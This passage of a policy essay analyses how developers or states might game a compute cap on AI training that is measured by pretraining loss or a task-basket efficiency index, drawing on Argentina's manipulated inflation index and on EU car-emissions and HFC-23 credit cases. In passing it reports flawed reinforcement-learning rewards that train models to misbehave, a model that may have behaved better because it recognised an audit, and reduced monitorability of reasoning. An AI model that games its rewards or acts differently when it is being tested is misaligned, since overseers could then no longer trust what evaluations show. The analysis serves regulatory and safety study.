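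Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because the loss on a token given zero probability is −ln(0). Less extreme errors can matter too. If a model gave the correct token a probability of one in a million once in every hundred tokens, those tokens alone would contribute about 0.14 to its average loss, which is almost a year of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate. An inspector who checked the loss on each token would immediately notice errors this crude.

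Smaller distortions are more worrying. Raising measured loss by 0.02 would have hidden about 11 months of OpenAI's progress at the 2022–2025 rate, though only about seven weeks at the 2026 rate. A developer could plausibly cause such a change through an ordinary-looking training decision, and the regulator would have to judge whether the developer would have made that decision anyway. Larsen and colleagues find this unclear in several cases, such as when a developer trains its model to predict several tokens at once. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data and, if necessary, train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer has hidden. Even this may fail if the developer has chosen training data whose effect on perplexity is hard to undo.

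Pretraining loss can be misleading even when the developer is honest. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more accurate model can have worse perplexity if its confidence has risen more than its accuracy justifies. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, is right 80% of the time and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 80%. Its loss is 0.50. A second model is right 85% of the time but always gives its preferred answer 99%. Its loss is 0.70, because confident mistakes are heavily penalized. If an inspector first rescaled the second model's confidence to 85%, its loss would fall to 0.42, below the first model's. Such a simple rescaling may not be enough for a real model, whose errors in confidence may vary from one kind of text to another.

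Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit would be worth having despite the risk of gaming. They expect that others would notice egregious cases and that developers could then improve the standard. Kaplan similarly suggests that scrutiny from regulators might deter gaming, according to The Rupture Brief. This seems right for crude sabotage, but it is less reassuring about small changes with a plausible technical purpose. Pachocki's post does not say who would judge such cases.

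### Pushing effort into reinforcement learning

Even developers that never distorted their loss could respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning. Kaplan argues that this could be more dangerous than allowing pretraining to continue. A company might train a smaller pretrained model intensively on rewarded tasks, or move ordinary next-token prediction into a later training stage, where the limit would not apply.

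The danger comes from mistakes in the rewards. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks. If a flaw in one lets a model score well by misbehaving, intensive training will make that behaviour more common. Kaplan links some of Anthropic's recent safety incidents to faulty environments.

Kaplan also compared four Claude models that Anthropic put through later training in the same period. An automated audit gave each one a score for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better:

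| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with better pretraining also behaved better, which fits Kaplan's view that stronger pretrained models learn more from alignment training. But four models from one company are a small sample, and Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the audit. The comparison does not test what Kaplan fears, which would require models with the same pretraining but different amounts of reinforcement learning.

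There is also a risk on the other side. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes their behaviour harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that monitor them to improve too. There seems to be too little evidence to settle which path is safer. It is much clearer that developers would shift effort to whatever the limit doesn't cover, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks would predict.

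### Methods that developers discover but do not use

A loss limit would not stop developers from finding better algorithms that could take them past the limit, and the unused potential would build up. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. If efficiency grows by 3× a year and a limit stays in place for two years, a developer that kept its training compute constant could use nine times as much effective compute when the limit ended, or if it broke the agreement at that point.

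Stein-Perlman worries that a foreign government might steal the methods, and that the companies would then probably abandon the limit. Lorica reports that Anthropic raised a related problem, that companies could use the intervening time to find better ways to train.

OpenAI's recent history may show what a sudden release of stored research progress looks like. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes much of the fall in loss during 2026 to two years of research that OpenAI applied at once, after failing to scale up pretraining in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, in similar terms. gw offers this as the simplest explanation but not an established one. No limit caused the delay, so the case illustrates only how quickly stored progress can reappear.

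Larsen and colleagues argue that a limit that creates an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress after it is lifted outweighs the time gained, and that developers might lift the limit gradually or never. Most ways of slowing AI create some kind of overhang. For example, a rule that moves compute away from research leaves chips that companies could quickly move back. Larsen and colleagues would still be much more enthusiastic about a loss limit if it came with restrictions on algorithmic research.

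### What applies to a task basket

Kaplan's point about cost is the dispute's best argument for measuring efficiency with a basket, but it applies only to models that customers use. In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on its index, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. At 14 points a year, the gap is about six months of progress, and M would not include that progress if the regulator measured only the models companies sold.

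The objection that loss leaves out reinforcement learning mostly doesn't apply to the basket, because the regulator would test models on it after they had finished training. A weaker version still applies, because models do better with good software tools and time to reason, and a regulator that tested them without these would underestimate what current methods can do. Anthropic's own comparison has this problem, since it tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

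Tokenizers should make little difference to scores on a basket, since an answer is right or wrong however the software splits the text. But a basket needs shared test material just as much as a loss measurement does. If each developer wrote its own basket, as each now measures loss on its own code, their scores would not be comparable, and each could easily lower M through its choice of tasks.

The overhang also remains under an efficiency index. Suppose real efficiency, E, rises to 9 and the regulator measures it perfectly, so the cap falls to a ninth of the ceiling K. Developers use the new methods in every run but keep the runs small. A developer that ignored the cap and trained with K FLOP would get 9K of effective compute. An index therefore has to remain enforceable for as long as the danger lasts, even if its basket is perfect.

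Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track it alongside a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the measurements. A regulator that uses a task basket could use loss as a cross-check, asking for an explanation if a developer's loss fell quickly while its basket score stayed flat.

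A regulator would have to expect false alarms. OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, but its ECI scores have not accelerated nearly as much. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested, only as a hypothesis, that differences in how well models use extra output tokens might explain the gap, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If OpenAI had been under a cap in 2026, a regulator could easily have mistaken this gap for evidence of gaming.

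## Argentina's inflation statistics: manipulation by the body that compiles the index

The body that compiles an index can distort it even if everyone it measures is honest. The best-known example is Argentina's consumer price index from 2007 to 2015. After the government replaced the officials who calculated the index, INDEC, the national statistics institute, reported much lower inflation than shoppers experienced. Although measuring prices is very different from measuring AI efficiency, a formula tied large payments to this index, and the government that controlled it gained from a low figure, as a state might under a compute cap.

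### From shop prices to a single figure

A consumer price index tracks the cost of what households usually buy. A statistics office surveys households to find what share of their spending goes on food, rent, transport and so on, and uses these shares as the index's weights. Its staff then record the prices of particular products in particular shops every month.

The calculation has two stages, which Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, sets out in a form close to official practice. The first stage averages the price changes within a category:

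R = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1 ÷ n)

Here r is a product's new price divided by its old one, and n is the number of products. If three brands of milk go up by 0%, 10% and 20%, the average rise is 9.7%. Multiplying the successive values of R together gives an index for the category. The second stage combines the categories:

index = Σ (weight × category index) ÷ Σ weights

Suppose goods take 60% of household spending and their prices rise by 20%, while services take 40% and their prices rise by 50%. Inflation is then 32%. With equal weights, the same price rises would give 35%.

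A statistics office that wants to report lower inflation can choose products whose prices rise slowly, record lower prices than shops charge, give little weight to the products whose prices are rising fastest, or change the total. A body that runs an effective-compute index could manipulate its tests, scores, weights and final estimate of efficiency, M, in the same ways.

### The takeover of INDEC

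Argentine inflation rose above 12% in 2006, despite subsidies and price controls. A timeline in *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) shows that the government tried to identify the shops in INDEC's sample before it took control of the institute. With that list, officials could have pressed the shops to hold their prices down, which would have lowered the index without anyone falsifying it.

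In January 2007 the government took direct control and removed Graciela Bevacqua, the official in charge of the index. President Néstor Kirchner appointed Beatriz Paglieri by decree to replace her. *Alegato Causa N° 5197/2007*, by the prosecutors who later brought the case to court (Luciani and Ipohorski Lenkiewicz, 2024), presents Paglieri as domestic trade secretary Guillermo Moreno's representative inside INDEC. Besides Bevacqua and her superior, Clyde Charré de Trabucchi, it lists ten staff who lost their posts, including INDEC's director.

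INDEC updated its estimate of January's inflation every week. The prosecutors' outline shows what happened to it:

| Estimate for January 2007 | Rise in prices since December |
|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1.5% |
| Week 2 | 2.1% |
| Week 3, before Paglieri arrived | 2.1% |
| Week 3, after Paglieri arrived | 1.5% |
| Week 4, after the removal of Bevacqua and Charré de Trabucchi | 1.1% |

Inflation of 2.1% a month compounds to 28% over a year, and 1.1% a month compounds to 14%. INDEC then reported 0.3% for February and no more than 0.8% for any month up to June.

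### What the courts established

The change of staff is documented, and a court found against the state over the removal of Cynthia Pok, who directed INDEC's household survey. The methods the new team used to lower the inflation figure are less certain. The prosecutors argued that the team brought in price data from outside the normal collection and had caps put into INDEC's software. They relied on testimony from INDEC staff and on expert examinations of its computer systems.

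In 2024 a court convicted Moreno and Paglieri of abuse of authority and the destruction of public records, for offences dating from 2006 and 2007. Moreno received a suspended three-year prison sentence and a six-year ban from public office, according to the Buenos Aires Times. La Voz reports that two other defendants went free. An appeal court upheld Moreno's conviction by a majority in May 2025, leaving the Supreme Court as his only remaining appeal (Cholila Online, 2025). The conviction is strong evidence that officials interfered with the index at the start, but it leaves largely open what happened over the next eight years.

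Critics also accused INDEC of recording the prices supermarkets had agreed with the government instead of the prices customers paid, and of dropping goods whose prices had jumped. Neither practice is among the offences in the conviction.

The government always defended its figures, arguing that private estimates of inflation came from small, unrepresentative samples. MercoPress (2013) reported that President Cristina Fernández, Kirchner's successor, denied any wrongdoing. According to El Cronista, federal judge Rodolfo Canicoba Corral dismissed one complaint against Moreno because there was no proof that anyone had altered the statistics. After another favourable ruling, El Cronista quoted Moreno as saying that the opposition had orchestrated the criticism and that nobody had accepted his offer of a technical debate.

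The complaint about small samples was reasonable, since many private estimates tracked only a few products. Answering it required far more data than a consultancy could collect by sending people to shops.

### Twenty thousand prices a day

Cavallo, then an economist at MIT, used software to collect prices from supermarket websites every day from October 2007 to March 2011. The data covered five Latin American countries, with an average of 20,752 products per retailer. The Argentine prices came from the country's largest supermarket chain, whose goods fell into categories that made up about 49% of the official basket. Cavallo combined the online prices with the official weights and compared the result with INDEC's figures for the same categories.

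Online prices in Argentina rose by an average of 20.14% a year, compared with 8.38% in the official figures. Over the whole period, the online index more than doubled, while the official one rose by 35%.

In the other four countries (Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela), inflation measured from supermarket websites was close to the official rate on average, so a flaw in the method is unlikely to explain this gap. The online rate was 3.00% in Chile, compared with an official 3.19%, and 27.43% in Venezuela, compared with 29.38%. The method therefore worked at both low and high inflation.

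Cavallo also tested other explanations for the Argentine gap. Data from a second supermarket, which sold only online and to richer customers, gave a similar result. The price of a basket of 45 basic foods, copied from INDEC's published method for measuring extreme poverty, rose by 91% online and 31% in the official figures. A difference between online and shop prices could not easily explain the gap either, because online customers would have had to be paying over 60% more than other customers of the same supermarket by March 2011.

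Cavallo also tested the accusation about agreed prices. The supermarket's website marked goods that were under a government agreement, and he found 597 of them. Each agreement lasted only a few weeks, and the shop then raised the price faster than usual. In the long run, their prices rose about as much as those of other goods, so recording them honestly would not have produced INDEC's figures. The test cannot rule out that INDEC kept recording an agreed price after the shop had stopped charging it. Even an index he built from only the goods with the lowest inflation in each group rose faster than INDEC's.

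### One third of the truth

The official index understated how fast prices were rising, but it tracked the ups and downs of inflation surprisingly well. Month by month, it followed online prices more closely in Argentina than in any of the other countries. The closest match Cavallo could find to the official figures was a third of the daily online inflation rate. This suggests that somebody changed the totals, which only a handful of people at INDEC saw, rather than the thousands of individual prices.

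The prosecutors describe a different method, caps in the software, but their account concerns early 2007, before Cavallo's data begin. The institute may also have used more than one method after that. During a farmers' strike in March 2008, the online price of basic foods rose sharply, while the official index for the same foods hardly moved. If the institute had simply cut every change to a third, the official index would still have shown a smaller rise.

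A proportional cut in reported growth would be hard to detect in an efficiency index. Suppose real efficiency, E, grows by 3× a year and a state reports only a third of that growth in logarithmic terms, so the reported index, M, is the cube root of E. After three years E is 27 and M is 3, so the cap is nine times too high. Yet M still rises whenever E does, and faster when E speeds up. A reviewer who checked only whether M and an outside estimate moved together would find nothing wrong.

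### Who gained from a low figure

A large share of Argentina's public debt was linked to inflation, so a lower index reduced what the government owed. Suppose the government owed a bondholder 100 pesos in October 2007, to be adjusted for inflation. If all prices had followed the supermarket figures, the bondholder would have been owed 200 pesos by March 2011. Under the official index, the debt would have been 135 pesos, about a third less. The prosecutors used a judgment from a lawsuit over government bonds as evidence in their case.

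Economists have suggested a second financial motive. By putting a low inflation forecast in the budget, the federal government could avoid sharing unexpected tax revenue with the provinces.

Cavallo doubts that money was the main reason, because the savings were small compared with the damage and uncertainty that the false figures caused. He thinks the government probably wanted to hide a rise in inflation that it expected to be short, and then found it harder each year to admit what it had done. If so, a compiler can distort an index for years without having planned to.

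A state that understated its developers' efficiency could end up in the same position. In the example above, one honest test after three years would correct M immediately, because the regulator compares each new model with a fixed reference curve. But the cap would have to fall to a ninth of its level overnight and the state would have to explain why, so it would be easier to report another low figure.

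The false index also distorted other statistics. INDEC put the extreme poverty rate at 2.5% and the overall poverty rate at 9.9%. Cavallo's adjustment for online food prices raised them to 6.69% and 25.9%.

To calculate economic growth, a statistics office removes the effect of rising prices from the value of what the country produces. If INDEC had used its consumer index for this, it would have had to report growth of over 10% for several years, which nobody would have believed. Instead, it used a separate price measure that rose faster. The government also raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012, which makes little sense if inflation was below 10%. These public inconsistencies were useful evidence against the official figure.

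### Whether people believed it

Households do not seem to have been fooled. In a monthly survey by Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires, people's inflation expectations followed the unofficial estimates, which were about ten percentage points above the official ones. UCLA Anderson Review's *Citizens Are Not Fooled by Fake Statistics* describes a 2016 study by Cavallo, Guillermo Cruces and Ricardo Perez-Truglia that used this survey and added an experiment.

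The experiment took place in 2012, during the manipulation, and produced 3,138 responses. The researchers showed people an inflation figure, told them whether it was official or unofficial, and asked what they thought inflation was and would be. An official figure of 10% had the same effect as an unofficial 20%, and an official 20% had the same effect as an unofficial 30%. People still used INDEC's figures but added about ten points to them.

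This would also have caused trouble for an honest INDEC. If it had suddenly published the true rate of 20%, people would presumably have taken it to mean 30%.

Knowing that the index was false also didn't help bondholders, because the contract referred to the official figure. Similarly, if the treaty calculated the cap from a state's M, other governments that were certain M was too low could not change the cap unless the treaty also gave them a way to challenge M.

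### Fines, censure and a statistical emergency

The government also tried to suppress competing estimates. In February 2011 it sent several economists letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with prison if they kept publishing. Notife's *Procesan a Moreno por sus abusos en defensa de la inflación oficial* reports that twelve consultancies had to pay, and that Judge Claudio Bonadio charged Moreno with abuse of authority for using the fines to silence them. The case began with a complaint by Jorge Todesca, whose firm was one of the twelve. Todesca ran INDEC from 2016 to 2019.

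The pressure mostly worked. Cavallo wrote that most of the economists had to comply and that seven provinces, which depended on federal money, had announced they would stop publishing their own price indexes. Online prices were harder to suppress because anyone could collect them from abroad.

Daniel and Lanata Briones argue in *Battles over numbers* (2019) that the dispute made the index an object of political struggle, with little real argument over method. They also conclude that lost trust and the spread of rival indexes seriously weakened the government's ability to control inflation.

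The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires its members to supply accurate economic data, but it was slow to act. It found Argentina in breach in July 2011, four and a half years after the takeover, issued a statement of concern in September 2012 and censured the country on 1 February 2013. The IMF (2013) gave Argentina until 29 September to correct its inflation and growth figures. MercoPress' *Argentina lashes back at the IMF but announces new CPI* (2013) reports that the economy minister, Hernán Lorenzino, complained that the IMF punishes countries that don't follow its prescriptions, but promised a new national index within the year.

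The manipulation ended only when voters elected a new government in late 2015. In 2016 that government declared a national statistical emergency, and the IMF (2016) lifted its censure on 9 November after finding that the rebuilt index met international standards.

Six years passed between the takeover and the censure, which would be too slow for a compute treaty. If real efficiency tripled every year, it would grow by a factor of 729 in that time.

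### Keeping an old basket

In 2026 Argentina had another dispute over the same index, this time about its weights, which still come from a 2004–05 survey of household spending. According to Fortune (2026), the basket gives cigarettes, newspapers, DVDs and landline phones an important place, and gives too little weight to services such as electricity and health care, whose prices have risen sharply as President Javier Milei's government has cut subsidies.

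INDEC had planned to switch to weights from a 2017–18 survey. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) reports that the change was due in mid-2025 and then in January 2026. On 2 February, eight days before the first release of the new index was due, INDEC's director, Marco Lavagna, resigned. According to MercoPress' *Argentina’s stats chief quits as Milei’s government freezes inflation index overhaul* (2026), the economy minister, Luis Caputo, then postponed the new index until the fall in inflation was secure, without setting a date. He said the change made "virtually no difference".

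One reason not to change a measure while inflation is falling is that people may suspect the new method explains part of the fall. But this reason is weaker when the two methods give similar results. The American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) called the delay interference and pointed out that the new method had been ready for over a year. El Cronista reported that opposition deputies filed a complaint accusing Caputo of waiting until utility price increases were over.

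The old basket gives slightly lower inflation. El Destape's *La inflación acumulada con Milei sería 15 puntos mayor* (2026) describes a consultancy's reconstruction of the index with the 2017–18 weights. Prices had risen by 344.3% since December 2023 on the new weights and by 328.8% on the old ones, so the new weights give a price level only 3.6% higher. By comparison, Cavallo's online index ended about 48% above the official one after three and a half years. In October, Núñez's *Inflación* (2026) compared the official annual rate of 33.4% with 36.2% for a basket that reflects spending in 2026. These differences between baskets can arise without anyone falsifying a price, and the official index is still valid by statistical standards.

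Outside pressure has not brought the update forward. The IMF's *Staff Report for the 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026) recalled the unreliable figures of 2007–2015 and urged Argentina to consider publishing inflation figures based on new weights soon and making INDEC more independent. The IMF's board released about $1 billion to Argentina that same month because the government had met most of its other conditions. On 24 November the cabinet chief, Diego Santilli, told the Senate that the existing index was "robust" and gave no date for a new one, according to Diario Jornada's *Santilli defendió la metodología del INdEC para medir la inflación* (2026). He also refused a senator's request for INDEC's internal technical reports, saying they were not public documents.

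The effect could be larger in an AI basket, because a small difference in score implies a large difference in compute. Suppose a new model beats the reference method, at equal compute, by 5 points on short questions and 15 points on long tasks, with b = 10 for both. An old basket with 90% short questions shows a gain of 6 points, so M is 4. A newer basket with 60% short questions shows a gain of 9 points, so M is almost 8. A state that put off the update would double the cap while reporting every score correctly. A treaty that fixes update dates in advance would at least make such delays visible.

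### A state that measures its own developers

The institute that collected Argentina's shop prices distorted the index by reporting different figures, while the shops themselves did nothing to distort it. The case is therefore weak evidence about AI developers that might hold back on a test, for which the behaviour of regulated companies is a closer guide. It is much stronger evidence about a treaty under which each state measures its own developers and gets a looser cap if the result is low.

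A state in that position would find it easier to falsify M than to order its companies to underperform. No model would have to do badly, no company would lose customers, and the developers might not even know. Inspectors who searched the models for hidden abilities would find nothing, because the models would have performed at full ability on the tests. To detect the fraud, inspectors would have to repeat the tests themselves, or at least recalculate M from the original answers.

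Argentina's government had to sideline a dozen specialists, and several of them later testified against it. A unit that runs one task basket might have only a few employees, so fewer people could object or testify afterwards. This is a good reason to include foreign staff in the unit, or to have a second state run the same tests.

What Cavallo did for prices would also be harder to do for AI. Supermarkets publish their prices because they want customers to see them. An outsider estimating M can test any model on sale, but also needs to know how much compute was used to train it. Developers often keep that figure secret, and a government that wanted to conceal the true value of M could order them to.

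## When regulated parties scored badly to get an easier target

Some environmental rules have given companies a reason to want bad results on official tests. European carmakers could get easier targets for later years by reporting high carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions in 2020. Under a United Nations scheme, chemical plants could earn more by producing more of a waste gas that they then destroyed. An AI developer would have a similar incentive if its training cap fell whenever its models scored well.

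### One year of readings behind a decade of car targets

The EU sets each carmaker a target for the average CO2 emissions of its new cars. Until 2020 these targets relied on a laboratory test from the 1970s. A more realistic test, the WLTP, began to replace it in 2017. The same car usually gets a higher reading on the new test, so the EU had to convert the old targets. During the changeover each new car got a figure from both tests, and Suarez, Komnos and colleagues (2023), in *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles*, explain how the conversion used them. Leaving out an adjustment for weight, a carmaker's target from 2021 was

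new target = old target × (its 2020 average on the new test ÷ its 2020 average on the old test)

Only the old test counted towards the 2020 target. A carmaker that reported higher emissions on the new test would therefore pay no penalty for it in 2020 and would get a looser target in 2021. The European Commission had also proposed to set the 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from the 2021 level, so the higher figure would have loosened those targets too.

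Suppose a carmaker's old target is 95 grams per kilometre, and its cars average 95 on the old test and 110 on the new one. Its new target is 110. If it overstates the new test result by 5%, the target becomes 115.5. A 15% cut for 2025 then brings the target to 98.2 grams instead of 93.5, so the carmaker avoids more than a quarter of the intended cut.

### Signs of inflated readings

In July 2018 the Commission said that carmakers' declared emissions on the new test were on average 4.5% higher than the measured values, and up to 13% higher for some models (Müller 2018, *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets*). The average came from 114 sets of test data, according to *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*, a notice from BVRLA, a British trade body for vehicle rental and leasing.

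The Commission also found some evidence that carmakers had set up their cars differently for the two tests, to get a high reading on the new one and a low reading on the old one. In some tests, for example, cars started with a run-down battery, so the engine burned extra fuel to charge it. *Ending the cheating and collusion* (2018), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, cites the Commission's estimate that the different setups added about 5%.

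The group's *Documents reveal* combines the two effects. A car that really emits 100 grams gets an official figure of about 110 grams. A 15% cut from that figure gives a target of 93.5 grams, so the carmaker has to reduce real emissions by only 6.5%.

The BVRLA notes that under the old test, the declared value was typically about 4% lower than the measured one. The gap changed direction when the incentive did, but part of the change came from the testing rules. The old rules let a carmaker apply one car's result to others that emitted up to 4% more. The new rules forbid carmakers from declaring less than the measured value, and require them to add a 1% margin if they run only one test.

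Carmakers denied any trickery. Volkswagen said that independent institutions carried out its tests, and the German industry association called higher figures counterproductive. The European association, ACEA, argued that many countries tax cars by their emissions, so a carmaker that overstated them would lose customers. ACEA still broadly agreed with the Commission's proposed remedies, according to Autovista24's *EU Commission wary of inflated CO2 levels in WLTP testing* (2018).

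Transport & Environment accepted the point about taxes but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that carmakers must have colluded because none would want to declare high figures alone. But each carmaker's target for 2021 to 2024 depended on its own figures, so it could gain without colluding. Only the later targets depended on an industry average. Cardella and Depew's students likewise held back when only their own output determined whether their pay rate fell.

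### Measured values replace declared ones

The European Commission closed much of the loophole in December 2018. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2043* (2018) required carmakers to report the measured value for every new car registered in 2020. Equipment that affects emissions had to be running in both tests if it was meant to work during them. If the authorities could not confirm that an earlier test had met these conditions, the carmaker had to repeat it under supervision. Four months later, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019) based the 2025 and 2030 targets on measured emissions.

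Suarez and colleagues at the Commission's research service later compared the declared and measured values for cars registered in 2020, using a final data set of 11.4 million cars. For cars other than electric ones, the declared values were on average 4.8% higher than the measured ones. For vans, the difference was 5.1%. The average target for new cars in 2025 came to 93.6 grams using the measured values, and would have been about 98 using the declared ones.

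The correction did not cover 2021 to 2024. Targets for those years still used declared values, so a carmaker with a large margin kept the benefit.

It is unclear how much of the 4.8% was deliberate. Carmakers have a legitimate reason to declare slightly more than they measure, because inspectors later test cars from the production line and a cautious figure makes failure less likely. But Hyundai and Kia averaged less than 2%, while Seat and Ford's German company averaged more than 6%. This suggests that carmakers didn't need a 5% margin for technical reasons. It also suggests that taxes and competition, which ACEA expected to keep carmakers from inflating their figures, were not strong enough to bring the declared values close to the measured ones.

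### Producing waste in order to destroy it

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) of the Kyoto Protocol let industrialised countries use credits from projects that reduced greenhouse gases in developing countries. Some of the largest projects were at factories that made HCFC-22, a refrigerant. Making HCFC-22 also creates a waste gas, HFC-23, and the factories earned credits for destroying it.

The CDM treated one tonne of HFC-23 as equivalent to 11,700 tonnes of CO2, and each credit stood for one tonne of CO2. Ignoring some smaller deductions, a plant therefore earned

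credits = tonnes of HCFC-22 × waste rate × 11,700

where the waste rate is the amount of HFC-23 produced per tonne of HCFC-22. The method had two safeguards, which Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 saga continues* (2011) describes. It gave no credit for a waste rate above 3% or for HCFC-22 output above the plant's highest past level.

Below those limits, a cleaner plant earned fewer credits. A factory that made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 at a waste rate of 3% would get about 3.5 million credits, but only 1.2 million if its engineers reduced the rate to 1%.

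Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010) estimated that the profit from the credits was up to five times the profit from selling HCFC-22. Carbon Market Watch campaigned against the scheme, but the CDM's own experts on its Methodologies Panel also concluded, in their *Note on AM0001*, that the credits could be worth more than the HCFC-22. By then, the CDM Executive Board had issued 52% of all its credits to 19 projects of this kind.

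*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) used data from the registered projects to compare periods when plants could claim credits with periods when they could not. The plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits. Their HCFC-22 output also seemed to depend mainly on the CDM's rules. *Unchecked*, a later report by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), another campaign group, reported that many plants produced exactly the amounts of both gases that were eligible for credits.

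This is better evidence of gaming than the carmakers' margins, because it shows how plants behaved with and without the incentive. If old equipment had caused the high waste rates, the rates should have stayed high when plants had no credits to earn. Schneider still concludes only that the claimed reductions "may partly not be real". The overall effect on emissions is also disputed, since the method gave no credit for some genuine reductions.

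The plants really did produce the waste, so more accurate meters would not have solved the problem. A test run honestly would be just as misleading if a developer had trained its model to be weak at the basket's tasks.

### Changing the baseline

UNFCCC (2005) records that the CDM's board asked for a review of the method in September 2004. The board later limited the method to plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, so nobody could build a new factory just to earn credits. But existing factories could still gain from a high waste rate.

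In 2010 campaigners formally requested a lower limit, and the board suspended the method later that year, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011). The experts then proposed cutting the highest creditable waste rate from 3% to 1% or 1.4%, and using a plant's average past output instead of its maximum. EIA's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011) reports that the board cut the permitted credits by two-thirds in November 2011. Lowering the waste rate from 3% to 1% would produce a cut of that size.

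A low limit removes the incentive to produce extra waste, because if no plant can get its waste rate below 1% and credits stop at 1%, waste above that rate earns nothing. Plants still have a reason to make more HCFC-22, up to the limit on output, and the EIA objected that the reform left this incentive in place. The reform was also slow to take effect. Carbon Market Watch's *AM0001 Revision request* (2010) proposed terms under which existing projects would switch to the new limit only when they renewed their right to earn credits.

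In a reply to Schneider, Calel (2011) argued that a better baseline would not solve the underlying problem, because the board could not credibly refuse to issue credits. Suppose a factory would emit 100 units a year if it released its waste and 2 if it destroyed the waste, while the owner's next-best business would emit 1. The factory is worth running only if it earns credits. The board would prefer the other business, and might announce that it will give the factory no credits. But once the factory is running, it will emit 100 units instead of 2 if the board refuses, so the board issues the credits. The owner expects this and runs the factory.

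In Calel's model, playing the game repeatedly doesn't help, because the owner does best by always running the factory and the board does best by always paying. Calel concluded that the board needed a way to bind itself, or that an international fund should pay directly for destroying the gas. An AI regulator could face a similar problem. If its government relied on a developer's models, the developer might reasonably doubt that the regulator would carry out a threat to stop it from training after a suspiciously low score.

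### Commitment and its limits

In theory, the ratchet effect disappears if the regulator commits to not using what it learns. European car policy partly did this. The 2019 regulation fixed the percentage cuts for 2025 and 2030 in advance, so a carmaker that did unusually well in 2022 would not automatically face a harder target later. Carmakers were therefore most tempted to look bad in a single year, 2020, and the Commission could concentrate its checks there.

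In 2023 the EU raised the required cut in new cars' CO2 emissions for 2030 from 37.5% to 55%. Suarez and colleagues attribute this to greater climate ambition, not to carmakers' results. Even so, a company deciding how much progress to reveal could no longer assume that the published schedule was final.

In the experiment by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, the freedom to change partners stopped most of the holding back. Carmakers did not have that freedom, because a company that wants to sell cars in the EU has to accept the EU's targets, however many rivals it has.

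With an effective-compute index, the regulator could not concentrate its checks on a single year, because developers would be tempted to score badly at every new measurement, as carmakers were in 2020.

### When a low emissions figure was the goal

For most of the period since 2000, European carmakers had the opposite incentive, which was to record low emissions on a test that hardly changed. Transport & Environment calculates that new cars' official emissions fell by 31% between 2000 and 2017, but their emissions on the road fell by only 10%. The gap between official and road emissions grew from 9% to 42%. Suarez and colleagues put the gap at almost 40% in 2017 and attribute it to loose test conditions. Carmakers could, for example, measure a car's air and rolling resistance under ideal conditions and test it at an unrealistically low weight.

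The new test narrowed the gap but did not close it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official figures with drivers' fuel records and found that the gap grew from 8% in 2018 to 14.1% in 2022, according to Clean Energy Wire (2024). Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy* gives larger figures from the Commission, 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesel. New cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, according to the European Environment Agency, so the EU can now track the gap across the whole fleet.

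Comparing official emissions figures with emissions on the road is a good way to catch carmakers that understate them, but it can make overstatement look honest. Official figures are normally too low, so a carmaker that inflated its 2020 figure by 5% would have brought it closer to what its cars emitted on the road. An inspector who looked only at the gap would have seen an improvement.

The later figures may reflect this. Between 2018 and 2022, official emissions fell by about 7.3% and road emissions by 2.3%. The five-percentage-point difference is close to the 4.8% by which carmakers over-declared in 2020, as one would expect if they dropped most of the extra margin once it stopped helping them. But ordinary optimisation for the new test would produce the same pattern, and the match could be a coincidence.

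### How the cases compare

| | Car baseline | HFC-23 | Road fuel gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measured | Carmakers declared a value after supervised tests | Plants monitored their own waste | Carmakers declared a value after supervised tests |
| Rule known in advance? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for decades |
| How the problem came to light | Officials compared declared and measured values | Researchers compared periods with and without credits | Researchers compared official figures with drivers' fuel use |
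| What helped | Measured values for the 2025 and 2030 targets | A lower limit on creditable waste | A more realistic test, then fuel meters |

In all three cases the companies knew the rule before they produced the data, and produced much of the data themselves. Regulators found the problem by comparing the official figure with one that affected the reward less or not at all.

The car baseline has the most encouraging outcome, mainly because the Commission found the problem two years before the year that counted. It also already had the authority to ask for the measured values. The CDM's board began its first review in 2004 but did not cut the credits until 2011, after the projects had earned a large share of all the credits in the scheme.

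### Where AI developers differ

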